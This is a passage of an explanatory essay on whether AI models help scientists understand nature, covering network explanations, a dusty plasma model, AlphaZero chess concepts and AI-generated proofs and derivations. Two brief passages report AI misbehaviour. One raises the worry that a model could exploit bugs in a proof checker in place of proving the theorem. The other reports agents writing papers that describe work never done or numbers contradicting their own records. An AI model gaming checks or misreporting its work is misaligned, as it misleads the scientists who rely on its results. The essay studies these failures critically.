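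Oh also compares these explanations with the reasons human experts give for their judgements. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that what experts attend to often differs from what they report, yet people still trust experts with good records. A good record is a reason to trust an expert's judgements, but not the expert's account of how they were reached. By the same reasoning, a network's record supports its outputs more than it supports anyone's explanation of them.

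*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help doctors understand what a system does, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions, even if the explanation does not reproduce the system's reasoning. Doctors could gain all of these benefits without learning what causes a disease.

The critics and defenders agree more than their titles suggest. Oh's defence treats an explanation of a model as a source of hypotheses that scientists must then test. Oh and Jin accept this use, but add that a feature is worth testing as a hypothesis only if it has outside support, such as existing theory or a similar system that scientists already understand.

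Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, published in its final form in 2026. They trained networks to recognise the disease in stained sections of human pancreas. Diabetes research has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin and sit in clusters of hormone-producing cells called islets. The best network relied more on two other kinds of islet cell and on nerve tissue. Explanations of the networks also led the researchers to measure the distance between islets and nearby fat cells. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex, body mass index and differences between groups of patients. The researchers suggested that substances from the fat cells might affect the islets.

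The distance measurements fall outside Oh and Jin's chain, because other biologists can make them without the network. Biologists now have evidence of an association they might not have looked for, but they do not know whether nearby fat harms the islets, the disease brings the fat closer, or something else causes both. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment, not just the statistical check that Oh describes. The network's reliance on other cells also does not show that beta cells matter less to the disease, since changes in the other cells may be easier to detect in an image.

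### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

Physicists have learned more from a model whose parts they could interpret from the start. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, levitated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma. A magnet kept the gas swirling so that the spheres moved around instead of settling into a pattern. The researchers recorded the paths in three dimensions and trained a model to account for each sphere's horizontal acceleration:

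aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the force on sphere i from sphere j, divided by the mass of i; eᵢ is the effect of the surroundings, also divided by that mass; and the last term is drag, which grows with the velocity vᵢ. Three small neural networks learned f, e and γ. The physicists supplied Newton's second law and the division into three kinds of force, but left the networks to learn how each force depends on position and size. On data kept out of training, the model's R² was above 0.99 in all five experiments.

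Yu and colleagues point out that this score shows only that the sum of the forces is right, since errors in one force might cancel errors in another. They therefore estimated each sphere's mass in two ways. The first used the drag on a sphere, which depends on its diameter, to work out the diameter and then the mass. The second used the forces between spheres, because when two spheres at the same height push on each other equally, the lighter one accelerates more. For one pair, the accelerations differed by a factor of 2.6, so one sphere was 2.6 times as heavy as the other. The two estimates, which came from different networks trained on the same recordings, agreed closely.

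Some of what the model learned confirmed existing theory. Ions streaming past a sphere form a positively charged wake beneath it, so two spheres at different heights should exert unequal forces on each other. At the shortest distance in one example, one force was about twice the other. For spheres at the same height, the force was close to a standard formula,

F = (A/ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the distance between the spheres, A depends on their charges, and λ, the screening length, describes how quickly the plasma weakens the force with distance.

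Two results departed from common assumptions. Physicists usually take λ to depend only on the plasma, but it was greater for larger spheres and varied almost threefold between pairs. The charge q was also wrong. At a given height, a sphere's charge should be proportional to its diameter, and its mass m is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so theory implies

q ∝ m^p, with p = 1/3

The measured p ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. A sphere with eight times the mass of another should have twice the charge, but at p = 0.80 it has about 5.3 times the charge.

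Yu and colleagues checked whether their method had created these departures by applying it to simulated spheres that obeyed the standard rules. It recovered the masses and charges well, though the simulated wakes made the screening length, λ, seem 35% shorter. The wakes may explain why λ depends on size in the experiments, and earlier research had reported a similar effect. Nobody has explained why the charges depart from the standard rules. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious candidate, but they should make p smaller than 1/3.

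Physicists therefore have a new anomaly in Kuhn's sense, but not a new explanation. It is a much better starting point than an autoencoder's copying error, because it concerns a known quantity and changes with pressure in a regular way. Physicists could recognise it without reading any weights because they knew what each network's output stood for, and so could plot the learned force and compare it with theory. The result also goes beyond the recovery of Newton's law from planetary orbits. Krenn and colleagues warn that rediscovering a known law is weak evidence that a method can find new ones, because researchers who know the answer may build it into their choices without noticing. Yu and colleagues could not have built in this result that way, because it contradicted what they expected.

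### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reported that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach those concepts to some of the world's best players.

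AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the corresponding list for an inferior one. They searched for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

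v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

They took each such v to represent a concept that might be behind AlphaZero's plan. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also tested the method on concepts that chess players already know. Strengthening a known concept inside the network let AlphaZero solve more puzzles that required it. This result, unlike a linear probe alone, gives evidence that the network uses these concepts.

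To find which of the search's candidate concepts were worth teaching, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept. They chose a version that seldom made the right moves in positions illustrating that concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

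Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
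| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

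This is encouraging, but four players and about a hundred answers are not much evidence. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned a more general lesson, to look for strange moves. They checked for this in the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on examples of a concept. No grandmasters studied random positions, so the experiment cannot distinguish between players learning the concepts and learning to look for strange moves.

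If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them much as Kuhn's Johnny learned to recognise swans. They could apply an idea to new cases, but nobody had given it a name or a definition. The researchers tried to describe the concepts but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. Oh and Jin's problem mostly doesn't arise in chess. A feature that helps a network recognise diabetes may play no part in causing the disease, but AlphaZero plays by the actual rules, so a plan that works in its calculations also works on the board.

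The result also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose to teach only the small fraction of concepts that had passed their tests. The rest may be familiar, useless or too hard to teach.

### Three roles and a test

Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways computers could contribute to scientific understanding. As a "computational microscope", a computer shows people something they cannot observe directly. For example, simulations of the coronavirus showed that sugar molecules on its spike protein behave differently depending on whether the spike is open or closed. As a source of inspiration, a computer produces something surprising that people make sense of. A search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised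 this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, and scientists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation. In both roles, people do the understanding. In the third, the computer is itself an "agent of understanding". Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this in science when they wrote in 2022.

The dusty plasma model served mainly as a microscope, and the pancreas networks as a source of inspiration. AlphaZero is harder to classify because people learned directly from its play as well as from researchers' interpretations of it.

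For the third role, Krenn and colleagues propose a test based on teaching. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of situations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. The test extends de Regt's criterion, since the student must be able to see what follows from the theory without calculating it exactly.

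The questioning is an important part of the test because a textbook can teach a theory without understanding anything, but it cannot answer a referee's new questions. AlphaZero would also fail, because it could not have told a grandmaster why a plan worked. It supplied good moves, while researchers found the concepts and selected the puzzles. But failing the test would not always show a lack of understanding, because some physicists who understand a theory very well teach it badly.

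Scientists may be unable to understand what a model has learned. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, in which Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn also thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

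Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, wants to develop methods for teaching scientists what a model has learned. According to the excerpt, as reported by Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they could not explain to their colleagues. A grandmaster only needs to find the right move and does not have to persuade other players that it is right.

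### Believing one understands

People can also wrongly think they understand a model or the world. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI tools encourage three such illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis, rather than only those that suit the tools. And they may think the tools are objective, although the tools reflect the views of the people who made them and supplied their data. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. For example, biologists who rely on AlphaFold might neglect questions they cannot answer with a single, motionless structure.

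Psychologists have good evidence for the first illusion in everyday life. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). People without technical training studied explanations of a model's individual outputs, and they became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it. Neither experiment studied scientists working in their own fields, who may be better at recognising gaps in their understanding.

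Experts can also think they understand a concept when they don't. One of the chess grandmasters solved a puzzle for a concept about gaining space, studied AlphaZero's continuation and commented, "Seems convincing to me." In a later puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept. This single case is weak evidence, but without the second set of puzzles the comment would have looked like a sign of learning.

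Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly worry that doctors will draw overconfident conclusions from unreliable explanations. Oh replies that human experts have the same weakness when they explain their own judgements, and that the remedy is to test explanations rather than abandon them. That is reasonable where tests exist, but doctors have little reason to test an explanation that matches what they already believe. If the X-ray networks' saliency maps had highlighted only the lungs, few people would have asked whether the networks were detecting the disease or some other difference between the hospitals.

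## AI systems that return proofs, derivations and theories

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play had to work out the ideas behind it themselves, because AlphaZero returns only moves. A large language model is just as opaque, but it returns text, which can contain a proof, a calculation or a theory. People can read, check and teach these without knowing anything about the model's weights.

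People can also judge a proof by checking it, without relying on the system's track record. Biologists accept AlphaFold's structures because earlier ones were right, but that record is weaker evidence for a protein unlike any in the training data. A proof is correct or incorrect whatever the training data contained, so a system that failed 99 times in 100 could still settle a question if people could recognise the one success. In 2026 AI systems settled many questions that had been open for decades, so the proofs cannot have been in their training data. People understand some of these results much better than others.

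### A counterexample anyone can check

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list, where each entry is a polynomial in the original numbers. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close enough together always go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that distant points must then go to different places too.

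Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, that refutes it. It sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand.

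The check does not explain why such a map exists. Because the polynomials have degree seven, the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. Tao says the construction looks like "a massive miracle" and that nobody would be likely to find it by brute force.

Other mathematicians later explained the example geometrically. Tao then rewrote their explanation, replacing ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent curved space inside a five-dimensional one. This version depends on fewer coincidences, though some remain. The formula was fully transparent from the start, but mathematicians still needed an explanation of the example.

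### A proof that experts could follow

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about how much a quantum computer can save when it answers a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits. If the computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives a small example of such a polynomial:

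f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

According to the conjecture, a polynomial of degree d whose values stay between 0 and 1, and vary by a reasonable amount, has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of 1/d, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the new polynomial until the polynomial hardly varies. For most random strings this takes at most a fixed power of T readings, so the quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer.

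PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of its run by combining and extending the work of several mathematicians. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case in August, studied the proof and wrote an exposition of it. They told PSI that the proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way".

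Aaronson, who had posed the question, did not yet understand the proof when writing *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Aaronson believed it because a computer had checked it and four experts had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson therefore knew that the answer was yes without yet understanding why. Neither Aaronson nor the experts needed to know how the model had found the proof.

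### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at the negative even numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard smooth estimate by not much more than √x.

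On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. There was no paper because, Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *No. 035*).

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the statement in Lean's standard library is the Riemann hypothesis, that Alpöge's files compile, and that they end in exactly that statement. These checks ruled out the possibility that an altered definition in the files had made the theorem trivial. Several independent programs also rechecked the proof's steps.

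The last precaution had become more important that year. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's files.

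Mathematicians are therefore about as certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true as they are of anything, but they have barely begun to understand why it is true. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. People could read the top-ranked proof, which was about idealised fluids without friction. The second, about ordinary fluids, had a clear general strategy, but the paper needed more work.

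Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can learn how the argument ends, but have to trust the Lean files for the rest.

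A reader can inspect every line of those files, as a reader could with a Babylonian eclipse table. A mathematician who relies on the files resembles the climate scientist's friend in Baumberger's example. The mathematician has far better grounds for belief than the friend, but is no better able to work out what would change if the situation were different.

### Answers and solutions

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. The two usually went together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI systems can. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a system that returns only a logical proof has given mathematicians an answer but not a solution.

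In the knot research that Duede discussed, the mathematicians' own proof provided both justification and understanding. When an AI system supplies the proof, a computer can guarantee the justification but not the understanding.

An argument that people can follow may still contain errors. Torres reports that, on the day of the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

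An AI system can also return a written proof that people struggle to read. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, compared the proof's text to the writing of "someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it named earlier work without discussing it.

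Sometimes a written proof differs from the one the computer checked. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the written proof would be learning from an argument that Lean had not checked. Oh and Jin found a similar gap in explanations of networks.

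Even an answer that nobody understands can redirect research. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^3 steps for large n. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many experts were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 gives about 5.6 million steps, while an exponent of 2 would give a million. Computer scientists now know that there is no point looking for a method with an exponent below 9/4, and that whatever made them expect 2 was misleading.

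### Fifty unpublished calculations

In physics, AI systems have done best at calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested them on 50 previously unpublished research-level problems, so no model could have memorised the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes one in which the solver must find a family of one-dimensional quantum systems with two adjustable parameters, and then a number that describes the system's behaviour at one special point.

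*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the scores rose. In preliminary results that Suvrat Raju, one of the test's makers, shared in September 2026, the leading models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched nearly 90% of the human answers. The makers then showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. In all but one case, it correctly replied that the mistake was in the human solution. This brought its score to 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem.

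Astra returned a derivation that the physicists could follow until they found their own mistake. A tumour classifier could not have corrected its examiners this way, because any disagreement with a pathologist's label is scored as an error and the output contains nothing that could change the pathologist's mind. One of the physicists, Andreas Karch, now sends Astra an old paper every day to look for missed errors.

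Faulty answer keys had also made models' scores too low on other tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an expert review of six physics tests, in which most of the apparent model errors examined came from wrong reference solutions, unclear questions or bad grading. After corrections, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of one well-known test rose from 47% to 79%.

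All these problems have definite answers within accepted theories. Raju told Kagan-Kans that physicists had "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Sous (2026) argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part has always been deciding which calculations matter, not doing them. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves far more strongly interacting electrons than any computer could have handled directly. He guessed a formula for their joint quantum state that had the right symmetry and behaved correctly in extreme cases. The guess was right, and he won a Nobel Prize for it.

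Calculation still matters a great deal to prediction, as Poisson showed when he worked out the bright spot from Fresnel's theory. An AI system that can do a derivation that would take an expert a day for $3 could do what Poisson did for many theories, finding consequences that their makers never noticed. By White's definitions, those consequences would be predictions of the theory, not of the AI system.

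### From theorems to nature

A proof establishes what follows from definitions and equations, but not whether the equations describe nature. For example, the Navier–Stokes result shows that a solution to the equations can break down at a singularity. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, and real water consists of molecules, so the result is no reason to expect infinite speeds in a river. A few days before OpenAI announced the result, Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that settling the question would not radically change how people model the weather. Weather modelers already know from experience how well the equations work.

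A system's output is a new claim about nature only if it is a hypothesis that observations could refute. Programs have long produced such hypotheses on a small scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a program published in the 1980s that looked for laws by testing whether ratios, products and differences of measured quantities stayed constant. Such a search can find regularities such as Kepler's third law. Mars orbits at 1.52 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and takes 1.88 years, and 1.52 cubed and 1.88 squared are both about 3.5.

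A robot called Adam, which King helped to build, represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It then ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King credits Adam with the first scientific discoveries that a machine made through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. Adam's hypotheses were predictions in the philosophers' sense, because it stated them before the experiments and the results could have shown them to be wrong.

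A scientific model written as equations or code has a similar advantage over a trained network. If an AI system returned the standard epidemic equations, an epidemiologist could lower the transmission rate, β, to see what would happen if people halved their contacts. But a readable formula can explain nothing, like Bode's law or the formulas that Vafa and colleagues extracted from their orbit network. It still has to pass tests in conditions it was not fitted to.

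Both programs worked with concepts people had given them. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could change its own descriptive language and invent concepts its designers did not specify. BACON could find Kepler's rule in a table of periods and distances, but arithmetic on those columns cannot produce the idea that the Sun's mass exerts a force.

Physicists have started to use AI systems on problems that may need new concepts. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) describes an 83-page paper by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI. The paper proposes a way to reconcile gravity with quantum theory, and Chandrasekaran developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over some months. Physicists disagree about whether the theory works. Verifying all the mathematics by computer would not settle whether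 gravity behaves this way.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI system could devise a new theory, as Einstein did, and not just derive a prediction from an existing one, as Poisson did. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

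By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the equivalence principle and Mercury's unexplained motion, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. No one yet had the equations that give the correct figure for the bending of starlight, and Einstein's first figure was half the right one. To pass, a system would have to find those equations, and the correct figure would be a novel prediction on any account of novelty. Other answers were also reasonable. In 1912 and 1913 Gunnar Nordström proposed theories of gravity in which light does not bend at all.

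It would be hard to keep later knowledge out. Libraries often catalogue a book under the year of its first edition, but the scanned copy may contain a later preface or footnotes. Developers also have to teach a model to answer questions, and they may introduce some modern physics if they use modern examples or a modern model to do this. The question could also supply much of Einstein's idea if it asked for a theory in which spacetime is curved. If the system returned a thousand theories, someone would have to choose the best without using what physicists learned later.

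Failure would also be ambiguous. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data.

Researchers have run a much easier test of this kind with the materials network that Boge discusses, which was trained only on papers published before a given date. The network successfully identified materials but gave no theory of why they would work.

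### Work without an answer key

Physicists could check the result of Hassabis's test because they already know which theory the system should reach, but they have no such answer for quantum gravity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results people can verify and how it performs on open-ended ones.

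*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested how well AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied one of their papers, an unpublished idea for continuing the work, and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, on subjects such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

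Requiring a paper to meet every condition is a strict standard, and the result does not show how close the best papers came. The fabrications are more informative. Lean would reject a proof with an invented step within hours, but a false claim about a simulation that nobody ran reads just like a true one. People can detect it only by checking the records or repeating the work.

A new theory of nature is even harder to check, because the decisive evidence may not be available when the theory appears. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, for example, but Galileo didn't observe the phases of Venus until 1610.
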